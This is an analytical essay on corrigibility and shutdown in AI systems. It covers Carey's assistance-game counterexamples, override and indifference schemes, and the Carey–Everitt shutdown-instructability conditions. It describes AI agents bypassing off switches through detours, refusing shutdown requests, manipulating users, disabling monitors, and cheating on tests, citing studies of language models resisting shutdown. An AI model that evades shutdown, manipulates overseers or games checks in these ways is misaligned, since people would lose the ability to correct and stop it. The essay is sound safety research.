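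The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. If the 52 in the correct formula is replaced with another number, k, and ε is 1%, the AI still follows every order for any k between about 1.005 and 200. A designer could therefore make the number 50 times too small, or nearly four times too large, without harming the human. At k = 0.9, however, the AI values the risky action at 1.1 even when θ is 1, so the safe action is never best by its formula and the human suffers the full loss of 50. The largest error in this formula is 51.1, which is smaller than the error of up to 100 in the complete reversal, yet the reversal causes no loss.

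Small enough errors are safe, though. If every value in the AI's formula is off by less than 0.37 and ε is 1%, the AI follows all orders. After an order for a, it prefers the risky action by 0.74, and two errors smaller than 0.37 can't close that gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for a different AI design, in which several safety goals take priority over the task. In that design, the human's net benefit stays at or above zero if the errors are small enough and the overseer shuts the AI down when its task looks harmful. Carey's sign error misstates the value of the risky action by 104 when θ is 1, which is far too large for any such guarantee to cover.

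### How the numbers produce the loss

Carey sets the fault probability at 10% and the loss at 50. Changing these numbers shows how much of the result depends on them. Let q be the probability of the sign error and L the size of the loss, so that the risky action is worth 2 or −L. A correct AI earns 1.5 on average and a faulty one earns (2 − L)/2. The human's best expected reward is then

V = 1.5(1 − q) + q(2 − L)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5q(1 + L).

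This is zero when q(1 + L) = 3, so the break-even fault probability for a loss of L is q = 3/(1 + L). All figures in this part are calculated from Carey's payoffs.

| Loss when θ = 1 | Break-even fault probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 50 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

With Carey's loss of 50, the human gains if the probability of a sign error is below 5.9%. Lowering it from Carey's 10% to 5% would raise the human's expected payoff from −1.05 to about +0.23. If the probability stays at 10%, the human gains if the loss is below 29. If the loss were ten times larger, the probability would have to be roughly ten times smaller for the human to gain, because the human's gain from a correct AI stays at 1.5.

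When losses are very large, the formula slightly overstates the break-even fault probability, because a correct AI also becomes more cautious. It obeys an order to take the risky action only if ε is below 2/(L + 2). If L is 1,000 and ε is 0.5%, it always takes the safe action, and the human gets 1 from it instead of 1.5. The break-even fault probability is then 0.2%, while the formula gives 0.3%.

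The result also depends on the proportion of humans whom the risky action would hurt. If a fraction c of humans have θ = 1, the value with Carey's other numbers is 2 − 6.1c, so the human gains if c is below about a third, even when one AI in ten is faulty.

In all of these variations, the human cannot avoid a faulty AI. Suppose instead that the manufacturer can test each AI before switching it on, and that the test catches a fraction d of the faulty ones without rejecting any correct ones. Each AI that fails the test stays off and is worth 0 instead of −24, so the value becomes −1.05 + 2.4d. The value reaches 0 when the test catches about 44% of the faulty AIs.

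The answer would also change if the human played the same game twice with the same AI and could leave it off the second time. If θ is 1 and the AI disobeyed in the first round, the human leaves it off and gets 0. If θ is 0, even a faulty AI is worth 2. The second round is worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45 on average, and the two rounds together are worth +0.40. This assumes that the human can absorb a loss of 50 and that the AI doesn't behave well in the first round just so that it will be used again. Carey's result is most relevant to faults that no test reveals in advance and whose first failure does too much damage to make up for later.

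### What a constructed example can prove

One could object that Carey's game proves little, because Carey chose the payoffs so that the human would lose, and modest changes to the numbers reverse the result.

That objection weakens any claim about how often supervision fails. The game provides no evidence that one real system in ten has a sign error, or that such an error would lose 25 times as much as the AI's best action gains. To estimate how often real overseers would lose, one would need to know the fault probability and the size of the loss for actual systems. One would also need to know how many errors make the safe action look worse for every θ, since other errors may be harmless.

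One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something always holds. The game shows that if the formula containing θ is wrong, the human may be unable to gain even when the AI is uncertain about θ, the prior is correct, and the human never makes a mistake. MIRI likewise presented the paper as showing that the known assurances depend on the system being free of errors.

Carey adds that, with "trivial modification" of the game, a wrong prior can produce the same problems as the sign error. Suppose the AI has the correct formula but begins almost certain that θ is 0. It ignores an order for a′ if it still gives θ = 1 a probability below 1/52 after the order. With ε at 1%, the order multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by 199, so the AI disobeys only if its prior probability for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 10,000. With such a prior, it takes the risky action every time, and the human's average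 is again −24.

So Carey is right about a game with one order, but a wrong prior is easier to correct than a wrong formula. A second order for a′ would multiply the odds by 199 again, and enough further orders would overcome any nonzero prior, but no number of orders would correct the sign error.

Adam Gleave, who advised on the blog post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, commented below it that, as far as he knew, Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors never believed their framework solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. He added that every method can fail if designers implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others.

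Hadfield-Menell's own statements support Gleave. He and his colleagues say they assume the robot's initial belief matches the true prior, and they warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that designing a current AI system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because existing methods cannot track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems.

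This reply corrects a misreading of the earlier papers but doesn't change Carey's result. Carey and Gleave still disagree about what to build. Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is achievable or even desirable, and prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Carey's faulty AI doesn't meet that condition, because it is certain of the formula that contains the error.

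Another participant in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argued that errors in the AI's model are a more serious problem than human irrationality, because an AI that knows exactly how a person tends to err can still learn from what they do. Carey's game fits this view. An honest human loses nothing with a correct AI, even if it expects wrong orders up to about 1.9% of the time. With the sign error, a human with θ = 1 loses everything the AI could have earned and 50 more.

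### Checking the model against past orders

An AI might be able to discover that its formula is wrong by comparing it with the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues suggested doing this through what they call policy mixing, in which the robot sometimes obeys blindly and sometimes acts on its own estimate, obeying blindly less often over time. In the version they tested, the robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it also computes the maximum likelihood estimate of θ from that order alone and works out what it would have done based on that estimate. If its choices match nearly all the orders, it starts acting on its own judgement after the trial. Otherwise it keeps obeying.

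Because the robot treats each order as the first one, ordinary human mistakes don't count against its model. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this estimate follows any first order that would be best for some θ. If the owner orders the wrong wash by accident, the robot infers different tastes and follows the order. A mismatch occurs only when no θ in the robot's model could justify the order, as happens with the sign error.

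Missing features can also create such a game. For example, a laundry robot might be able to wash at 30, 40 or 60 degrees but model the owner's preferences only as a simple weight on temperature. If the owner prefers hotter washes, 60 is best, and if they prefer cooler ones, 30 is best. No weight makes 40 the best choice, so an owner who orders 40 because of a particular dye will get 30 or 60 instead. Adding a feature for the dye would let the robot account for the order.

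In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten features, the robot's model contained between one and twenty features. The simulation drew the features and the human's weights at random from a standard normal distribution, and the human was noisily rational with β = 2. If the robot's model has only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever be best, so the robot would reject the other eight whatever the human wanted. With all ten features, each action is best for some set of weights. This difference helps explain why robots with missing features disobeyed too often.

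Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot missing enough features could disobey the first order and never really recover, ending up "confidently wrong". He concluded that how much a robot should defer depends on how well its designers think they have identified what matters. He suggested that a self-driving car may be ready to rely on its own judgement, while a robot with a less complete model should obey for a long initial period.

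The same geometry shows when the check would fail in a trial of ten orders. Once the model has nine features, each of ten randomly generated actions can be best for some choice of weights. A robot missing only one of the ten features could therefore agree with every order during the trial, and the check would not reveal that a feature was missing.

Policy mixing would solve a repeated version of Carey's first game. A human with θ = 1 orders the safe action in every round of the trial, while the faulty AI would have taken the risky one each time. Their agreement is zero, so the AI keeps obeying and the human gets 1 a round. A human with θ = 0 orders the risky action and the AI agrees every time, so it keeps taking the action this human wants. The human's average is 1.5 a round even with a faulty AI. Carey accepts that policy mixing would stop the AI from carrying out a bad plan, as long as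 the AI's model is not broken.

The trial must also include situations where the fault matters. If one load of laundry in twenty contains a wool coat, there is a 60% chance that the first ten loads contain none. A robot with a sign error in its formula for woollens could then pass the check and boil the first coat it washes on its own judgement. If the ten loads include one coat, the robot still agrees with nine of the ten orders, which may be enough to pass if the designer tolerates some mismatches. A trial would need 59 loads to have a 95% chance of including a coat. A careful owner would lose little from the longer trial, apart from the effort of giving the orders.

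A mismatch also doesn't show whether the human or the robot is wrong. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether an AI could distinguish an irrational human from one who cares about something the AI cannot observe. Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it could not, because the same behaviour fits both explanations. Policy mixing avoids the question by having the robot obey either way. This protects the human from a faulty model, but if the human often gives bad orders, the robot follows them even when it might have chosen better.

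Carey's objection to policy mixing uses an error that the check cannot detect even in principle. In each round the human chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻, and then the game returns to its start. The AI's model represents the two as a single action. Whenever the AI chooses that action itself, it performs a⁻.

During the trial the AI carries out the human's orders, and the human always gets a⁺. The AI's model contains only one available action, so every order matches what the AI would have chosen and the agreement is perfect. After the trial the AI acts on its own judgement and performs a⁻ in every round. If a⁺ is worth 1 and a⁻ is worth −50, the human gains 10 over ten trial rounds, and the total falls to −40 after the eleventh round. The human can't avoid this by deliberately failing the check, because the AI can't tell one order from another and counts them all as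 agreement.

The example requires the AI to distinguish the two actions when it obeys but not when it evaluates its model, which can happen if different parts of the software handle obeying and evaluating. A laundry robot might pass the owner's button presses straight to the machine during the trial, while its own model lists both the wool programme and the standard one as "wash". Once it starts choosing for itself, it selects "wash" and always gets the standard programme. Carey adds that a⁺ could be shutting down, in which case the AI would pass the check and then permanently ignore instructions to switch off.

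## Shutdown by request, by override and by compensation

An off switch helps the human in Carey's game only if the faulty AI reaches the state where the switch works and cannot refuse the order there. Carey's paper tests this with six variants of the game. One AI in ten is still faulty. The safe action is still worth 1 and ends the game, but the risky action now takes two steps. The first leads to a button state, where the human can order a shutdown worth 0. The second is still worth 2 − 52θ, which the faulty AI calculates as 2 + 52θ.

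In the last four variants, the AI can also take a detour, which leads to the same risky payoff without passing through the button state.

| Variant | What the faulty AI does if θ = 1 | Human's best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown request that the AI may refuse | Refuses and carries on | −1.05 |
| Hard-coded override | Enters the button state, where the human stops it | 1.45 |
| Override, with a free detour | Takes the detour | −1.05 |
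| Override and detour, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Switches itself off, as a correct AI also does | 0 |
| Override and compensation for shutdown, with a detour that costs the AI 0.01 | Enters the button state, where the human stops it | At least 0.9 |
| Override and compensation for shutdown, with a detour that pays the AI 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.05 |

Carey gives the value of 0 and a strategy worth 0.9 that works for both the plain override and the costly detour. The other values follow from the payoffs.

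### A request that the AI can refuse

In the button state, the faulty AI values carrying on at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1, and shutting down at 0. It therefore treats a shutdown order as a mistake, just as it treated an order to take the safe action, and carries on. The human's best result is −1.05, the same as with no switch.

A correct AI does obey a shutdown request. Suppose a human with θ = 1 orders the risky action by mistake and then asks for a shutdown. The AI infers that one of the two orders was probably a mistake. An accidental shutdown order is less likely than an accidental risky order, because the human has three possible orders in the button state and only two at the start. The AI therefore assigns about 60% probability to θ = 1, values continuing at about −29, and shuts down. A request can thus undo a human's mistake but not the sign error.

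This also makes requests hard to test. If a tester let the AIs reach the button state on a human's order and then asked each one to shut down, 90% would comply. But an honest human only needs to ask after an AI has ignored an order to take the safe action. Every AI that ignores such an order is faulty, and every request the human needed to make would fail.

Current language models sometimes refuse too. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran 63,000 tests in which a shutdown request interrupted one of seven models during a software task. The models could check whether the request was genuine. On three sets of tasks, they failed to comply 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of the time, and the highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7%. On the set that used real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Carey's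 faulty AI similarly never doubts who gave the order, only whether the order was right. The low overall rates are weak evidence about how a model with a faulty goal would respond, because nothing in these tasks made a shutdown necessary.

### An override and a way around it

With a hard-coded override, the AI must shut down when the human orders it to. In Carey's strategy, the human orders the safe action first and a shutdown second, whatever θ is. A correct AI takes the safe action, which is worth 1. A faulty AI moves toward the risky payoff, and the human shuts it down in the button state, for a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

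A human with θ = 0 can do better by ordering the risky action and letting either AI finish, which is worth 2. If only humans with θ = 1 use Carey's strategy, the overall value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45.

The override therefore raises the human's best result by 2.5, which is the expected loss from a 5% chance of losing 50. If a fraction q of AIs are faulty, the best result with the override is 1.5 − 0.5q. This doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and the human would gain even if every AI were faulty. Without the override, the human loses if more than 5.9% of AIs are faulty.

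The faulty AI enters the button state because it puts the chance of a shutdown at ε/3, or less than 1 in 300. It assumes the human would order one only by mistake. In fact, a human with θ = 1 will always order a shutdown.

A detour around the button state is enough to defeat the override if taking it loses no reward. Before it knows θ, the faulty AI expects the risky action to yield an average reward of 28. The button state now has four possible orders, so with ε at 1%, the AI puts the chance of an accidental shutdown at 0.25%, which lowers its expected reward by about 0.07. It therefore takes the detour, and the human's best result falls back to −1.05. A correct AI has a reason to go through the button state, because it knows that the human's first order may have been a slip and that the human can correct it there.

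The faulty AI would stay on the path with the button if the detour carried a penalty above 0.07. This threshold is so low only because the AI misjudges the human. An AI with the same sign error that knew θ was 1 and that the human would always stop it would be much harder to keep on that path. By its own formula, it would get 54 from the detour, 1 from the safe action and 0 from the button state, so it would take the detour at any penalty below 53.

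How a trained system responds to an override depends partly on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some algorithms behave as if overrides did not exist, while others act to avoid them.

### A reward for shutting down

A designer might try to keep the AI near the switch by rewarding it for shutting down. Carey adds a reward of 100 for shutdown to both the correct and the faulty formula, although a shutdown is still worth 0 to the human. A correct AI can earn at most 2 by working, and a faulty one at most 54, so both go to the button state and switch themselves off. The human therefore gets 0 under every strategy.

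A smaller reward doesn't solve the problem, because the faulty AI still takes the detour if the reward is below 2, and the correct AI always switches itself off if it is above 2.

When the reward is between 2 and 54, the human can still gain a little. Suppose it is 10. Under the faulty formula, a human with θ = 0 should want a shutdown and one with θ = 1 should want the risky action, so the faulty AI can infer something about θ from the human's orders. The human can exploit this by lying. If θ is 1, the human orders the path to the button state and stops the AI there. If θ is 0, the human orders the detour and gets 2. Only the faulty AI ever does any work, and the human's expected reward is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1.

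Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this dilemma in *Corrigibility*. An AI that gets too little reward for a shutdown will sacrifice some task performance to make one less likely, and an AI that gets too much will do the same to make one more likely. They warn that an AI that wants to shut down but cannot press its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. The result in Carey's variant is 0 rather than a loss because the AI can press the button itself.

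Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes turning this behaviour into a safeguard. The AI's main goal would be to switch itself off, but only an AI with dangerous abilities could reach the switch. A weaker AI would settle for its second goal, the useful task. This safeguard separates AIs by ability, but the two AIs in Carey's game are equally able and differ only in their formulas, so it would switch off both or neither. Conitzer also worries that developers would make the switch harder to reach each time an AI succeeded, and that people might come to depend on an AI that one day switches itself off.

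### Compensation that makes the AI indifferent

No fixed reward suits both AIs, because they expect different amounts from carrying on. Utility indifference gets around this by paying each AI, when it shuts down, whatever it expected to earn otherwise. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, defined it for a random event that either triggers a shutdown or does not. The AI's original utility u stays the same in every outcome without a shutdown. In an outcome with a shutdown, the new utility is

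v = u − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ is what the AI would expect on average after a shutdown and U₀ is what it would expect if the same history continued without one. The average of v is then U₀ in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by changing the probability of a shutdown.

For the faulty AI, U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 28. Carey tests what the paper calls a "very naive" version, in which shutting down pays the AI whatever its own formula says the risky action would have paid. An accidental shutdown no longer costs the AI anything, so its choice between the two routes depends only on the price of the detour:

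- If the detour costs 0.01, it is worth 27.99 and the button state is worth 28. The AI enters the button state, and the human can get 0.9 with the same strategy as before.
- If the detour pays 0.01, it is worth 28.01. The AI takes it, and the human's best result is −1.05.

The 0.01 appears only in the AI's formula, since the detour itself makes no difference to the human. A change of 0.02 in the AI's reward therefore leaves the human worse off by at least 1.95. Carey considers a slight benefit from the detour just as realistic as a slight loss.

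Armstrong had already noted that the formula leaves utilities unchanged in outcomes where the random event never happens, and warned that a self-improving AI might make misbehaviour in those outcomes more attractive. Carey's detour leads to one of those outcomes. The compensation makes the AI indifferent to what happens in the button state, but the AI can still prefer to enter or avoid that state.

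### When two options are exactly equal

Compensation also creates ties, because the AI now values carrying on and shutting down equally in the button state, even if nobody has ordered a shutdown. A human with θ = 0 who wants the AI to finish therefore can't be sure that it will. When the penalty for the detour is 0.01, the human can count on only 0.9, although they would get 1.45 if the AI broke ties in the human's favor.

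Carey considers extending the compensation so that the AI is also indifferent between the button state and the detour. Several actions are then often equally good, so the model doesn't determine which one the AI takes. If the AI broke ties by deferring to the human, it would defer in every button state, because compensation would make shutting down exactly as good as the best alternative. It would also defer whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving the AI autonomy, and leaves the problem unsolved.

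The objection is weak within Carey's games, because the human there knows θ and makes no mistakes. An AI that followed every order would therefore be worth 1.5, more than in any of the six variants. Deference reduces value when the human makes mistakes that the AI could have corrected, as in the supervision model of Milli and colleagues.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, breaks the tie without giving up autonomy. The AI can refuse a shutdown without penalty. Its reward for each action is what it would expect if it were going to refuse, plus a small bonus if it accepts instead. Because it can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to take a detour to avoid a shutdown order, and the bonus leads it to accept one. If there is no order, it carries on with its task.

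With the detour that lowers the AI's reward, this design would guarantee the human 1.45. It would not help if the detour raised the AI's reward by 0.01, because the AI would take the detour for that gain alone. Hudson notes that disrupting the shutdown channel must lower the AI's reward at least a little, and that an AI may also prevent a shutdown as a side effect of doing something else.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut a model down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. This prompt made the models accept shutdown, but they still cheated about 92% of the time.

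Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor, addresses the detour directly. The AI plans for two imagined cases, one with a shutdown order and one without, and ignores its own influence on which of them happens. It receives a penalty if it fails to shut down in the case with an order. With a penalty of 0.5, the faulty AI would gain 0.01 from the detour in the case without an order and lose 0.5 in the case with one. It therefore goes to the button state, and the human's best result is again 1.45.

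Under utility indifference, the AI plans as if no shutdown order will come, so it has no reason to stay able to obey one. Causal indifference gives it a reason, but the designer has to get both the penalty and the definition of shutting down right. Carey and Everitt also construct a case in which causal indifference fails to keep the human in control.

### The corrigibility criteria

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They set out five criteria for an AI with a shutdown button, and Carey identifies which variants violate each of the first four.

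| A corrigible AI should | Variants that violate this |
|---|---|
| Have an incentive to shut down when the human presses the button | Shutdown request |
| Have no incentive to prevent the human from pressing it | Free detour; compensation with a detour that pays 0.01 |
| Have no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone to press it | Reward of 100 |
| Have an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders | Free detour; compensation with a detour that pays 0.01 |
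| Otherwise pursue its task | Reward of 100, because even a correct AI does no work |

The two detour variants appear twice because Carey also interprets the detour as the AI turning itself into an agent that can no longer shut down.

Soares and colleagues had found the same weakness in a more careful version of utility indifference than Carey's. In their model, the compensation covers everything the AI does before the human decides whether to press the button. They prove that the AI will not give up anything to make sure that the machines it builds obey shutdown orders, so it will build machines that ignore those orders if they are even slightly more useful.

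Their other objection applies even if the AI's goal is exactly right. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it can arrange to be shut down whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the compensation for a shutdown equals what the AI expects when there is no shutdown, and the coin has then always landed heads. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

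In the coin example, the human gets 5 on average either way. But the same reasoning would lead the AI to choose a 1% chance of 10 over a guaranteed 9, if it could arrange a shutdown in the other 99% of cases. The AI would value the gamble at 10, while the human would get 0.1 on average instead of 9.

An AI can meet the criteria without the human gaining, or break some of them without the human losing. The AI with a reward of 100 breaks two of them, and the human loses nothing. Hudson's AI counts as corrigible by Hudson's definition even if it takes the detour for a reward of 0.01, because it isn't trying to avoid a shutdown, but the human loses 1.05 on average.

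### A module that works when the rest is wrong

Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for the moment when every other safeguard has failed. It should not depend on the reward, the prior and the AI's list of actions all being free of serious errors. Some part of the system has to work, so Carey proposes making that part a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could rigorously verify. The proposal has three requirements, which should hold across a broad range of errors elsewhere in the system:

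- The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the AI's actions.
- The AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The AI has some small incentive to keep the module.

If there is no detour, the override alone is worth 1.45 to the human. If there is a detour, the two conditions on incentives are needed, because they have the same effect as making the detour reduce the AI's reward by 0.01 instead of increasing it by 0.01.

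These incentives are the difficult part. An incentive is normally part of the AI's reward, where the sign error was. If a similar error reversed the incentive to keep the module, the human would be back at −1.05, even if the module worked perfectly. The incentive therefore needs as much verification as the switch. The size it needs to be also depends on what the AI expects. In the variant with a free detour, 0.1 is enough for an AI that thinks shutdown orders are rare slips, but an AI that knew an order was coming would need an incentive of more than 50. Carey thinks the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning framework could describe a system that meets the requirements, but does not construct one.

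*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows how a designer might avoid choosing the size. Its design formally tests whether the off switch works, meaning whether the AI would enter the off state if it waited for the human and then received an off order. If keeping the switch working takes strict priority over the task, no benefit to the task can outweigh it, whether 0.01 or 53. The test would still have to be correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as a significant challenge to verify emergency mechanisms against human error and exploitation by capable AI systems.

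### Whether the remedy is worth its cost

The value of such a module depends on how likely an AI is to resist when someone needs to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the usual reasons for expecting this resistance need substantial further assumptions, at least when the concern is existential catastrophe.

One of Thorstad's targets is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press whenever it prefers the outcome of continuing to run. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A person's request gives the AI evidence that continuing would be harmful, and if the AI also cares about people's wishes, it has another reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that wants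 to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to.

A correct AI in Carey's game behaves as Thorstad expects: it obeys a shutdown request because of what the request reveals about θ. The sign error breaks this mechanism, because under the faulty formula a shutdown request can only be a slip. Carey's game therefore states the kind of assumption Thorstad asks for, that the AI is badly wrong about what people want, but it simply assumes that one AI in ten has this fault. If Thorstad is right that such faults are rare, the values in the table still hold but matter less in practice.

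Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under this assumption, training gives no evidence about how the AI will behave in situations it has never met. Thorstad replies that current models do generalise from their training, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason to doubt that trained models pick up arbitrary goals, but it is less reassuring about a programmer's sign error, which does not come from training.

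The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, three of thirteen models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time to finish a list of problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less in two of the three but left the third at 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. Thorstad's complaint that this is one study of one task is now weaker, because Biyani and colleagues have since found some refusals across three sets of tasks. But they did not test situations in which carrying on would cause a catastrophe, so that part of the complaint stands.

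Thorstad's other concern is the "safety tax", the performance that developers give up for safety. One proposal for preventing shutdown resistance is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they don't resist shutdown to gain time. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, such an agent chooses the shorter run half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. This tax can be avoided, since Hudson proves that an ideal agent with the transformed goal performs as well as one with the original goal until someone requests a change.

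With Carey's payoffs and no detour, an override raises the human's best result by 25q, where q is the probability of a faulty AI. When one AI in ten is faulty, the override is worth 2.5, and a human who would otherwise leave the AI off should accept a loss of up to 1.45 to have it. When one in a hundred is faulty, the human already gets about 1.25 without an override, which would add only 0.25. A remedy that reduced the payoff by 0.5 a game would therefore be worth having in the first case but not in the second.

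## Conditions under which the human cannot lose

In two of Carey's games, whether the human could gain depended on whether a detour lowered or raised the AI's reward by 0.01. A designer would rather know which properties rule out a loss in any game, and Carey and Everitt prove that three together are enough: the AI shuts down when the human asks, the human asks whenever they should, and shutting the AI down does no harm on average.

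Their model, called a shutdown problem, has five steps:

1. The AI makes a first decision, which may affect what the human believes or whether anyone can still switch the AI off.
2. The human asks for a shutdown (H = 0) or lets the AI continue (H = 1).
3. The AI makes another decision, such as whether to comply.
4. The AI shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running (S = 1).
5. The human receives a utility, U.

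A shutdown counts only if every agent that the AI has built also stops. The human gives orders only about shutdown. Because the model includes no assumptions about what the AI is trying to achieve, its results apply to an AI with a sign error, a wrong prior or any other fault. They also apply to longer interactions, because at any moment one can treat everything the AI has done so far as its first decision.

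### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let x stand for everything the human knows when deciding whether to ask for a shutdown. Let Z be the utility the human would receive if the AI shut down at that point. The conditions are:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for a shutdown, the AI shuts down with certainty. The "do" means that the request is set by hand, so the condition also covers requests that this human would never make.
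- Vigilance: if E[U | x] < E[Z | x], then H = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting matters run is worse on average.
- Caution: E[Z] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the AI down leaves the human no worse off than the zero level.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant. The AI shares responsibility for vigilance because it can lie to the human or withhold information.

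A human can be vigilant without knowing anything about the AI, by always asking for a shutdown. Better information only lets them ask less often while remaining vigilant. But the definition uses the true averages under the AI's actual policy, so a careful human who misjudges the odds and lets a harmful AI continue is not vigilant.

Caution is also defined as an average, and Z includes the effects of everything the AI did before the shutdown. An AI that has already produced a gain of 40 for the human could therefore make its own shutdown cause a loss of 30 and still count as cautious.

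### Why the three conditions are enough

Proposition 6 of Carey and Everitt states that a shutdown instructable AI gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Their proof can be shortened to four steps:

1. Suppose that, with some positive probability, the human is in a situation x where E[U | x] < E[Z | x]. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown there.
2. An obedient AI then shuts down, so the human receives exactly Z. That makes E[U | x] equal to E[Z | x], which contradicts step 1. No such situation exists.
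3. In every situation that can arise, then, E[U | x] ≥ E[Z | x]. The AI's response to a request cannot change what the human knew beforehand, so averaging both sides over x gives E[U] ≥ E[Z].
4. Caution says that E[Z] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The proof only requires the AI to obey requests that the human actually makes. Carey and Everitt call an AI "weakly" shutdown instructable if it obeys those requests and meets the other two conditions. This weaker form is enough to prevent a loss, but the stronger form matters when the human's wishes or behaviour change.

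### Removing one condition at a time

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation at +1 and the other half at −1, and ending it is worth 0. Left alone, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation. If the chatbot manipulates them, they ask for the opposite of what they want. The chatbot can then obey the request or do the reverse. Working through the four combinations gives:

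| What the chatbot does | User's average utility | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 0.5 | None |
| Doesn't manipulate, does the reverse | −0.5 | Obedience |
| Manipulates, obeys | −0.5 | Vigilance |
| Manipulates, does the reverse | 0.5 | Obedience |

In the third row, the chatbot follows every request and the user still loses, because manipulation has reversed what the user asks for. In the last row, the two reversals cancel out, and the user does as well as with the honest chatbot. The three conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

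The larger the possible loss, the fewer ignored shutdown requests the human can tolerate. In the earlier example with tasks worth +2 or −50, a human who stops every bad task gets an average of 1. If the AI ignores one shutdown request in ten, the average falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−50) = −1.5. The average is negative whenever the AI ignores more than 4% of requests, the same limit as for an overseer who allows some of the bad actions.

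To obey with certainty, an AI must also accept that a genuine request is genuine. On one set of command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues found that 38.6% of noncompliant responses described the shutdown request as suspicious.

Caution excludes an AI that has made switching it off more harmful than keeping it. Suppose a firm hands its accounts to an AI, which converts all the records into a format that only it can read. Compared with never having started, the firm is now 20 worse off if it keeps the AI and 30 worse off if it switches it off. The firm loses 20 even though the manager is vigilant and the AI would obey a shutdown request, because the manager prefers losing 20 to losing 30 and so doesn't make the request.

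Compensating an AI for shutdown, as in Carey's games, doesn't ensure that the human stays vigilant either. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the AI's reward favours manipulating the human, who then sometimes fails to ask for a needed shutdown. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the AI chooses to manipulate, and the human's average is −0.25. Carey and Everitt prove that each method can produce a shutdown instructable AI, but only by assuming that the AI's best plan leaves the human vigilant. Carey's games satisfy this assumption because the human knows everything relevant and the AI cannot mislead them.

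An AI that meets all three conditions can still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. The conditions protect only the human's average utility, whereas the informal definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues includes a ban on manipulation.

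### An AI that stops without being asked

Constant supervision may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that stops when it should, whether or not anyone asks. They call it "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down with certainty in every situation x where E[U | x] < E[Z | x]. If such an AI is also cautious, the human cannot lose on average. The proof is the same as before, except that the AI's own judgement replaces the human's request and the AI's obedience.

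The manipulative chatbot that does the opposite of every request is shutdown aligned because it works out what users want and stops for those who dislike the conversation, even though they asked it to continue.

Carey and Everitt prove that, under some conditions, an AI can stop at the right times, and so be shutdown aligned, only by keeping the human vigilant and following their requests. The result applies to a cautious AI that controls its own shutdown and doesn't shut down every time. Whenever the human might be asking for a shutdown, or might have failed to ask for a needed one, the AI must also be too uncertain about the human's values to rule out that shutdown is better.

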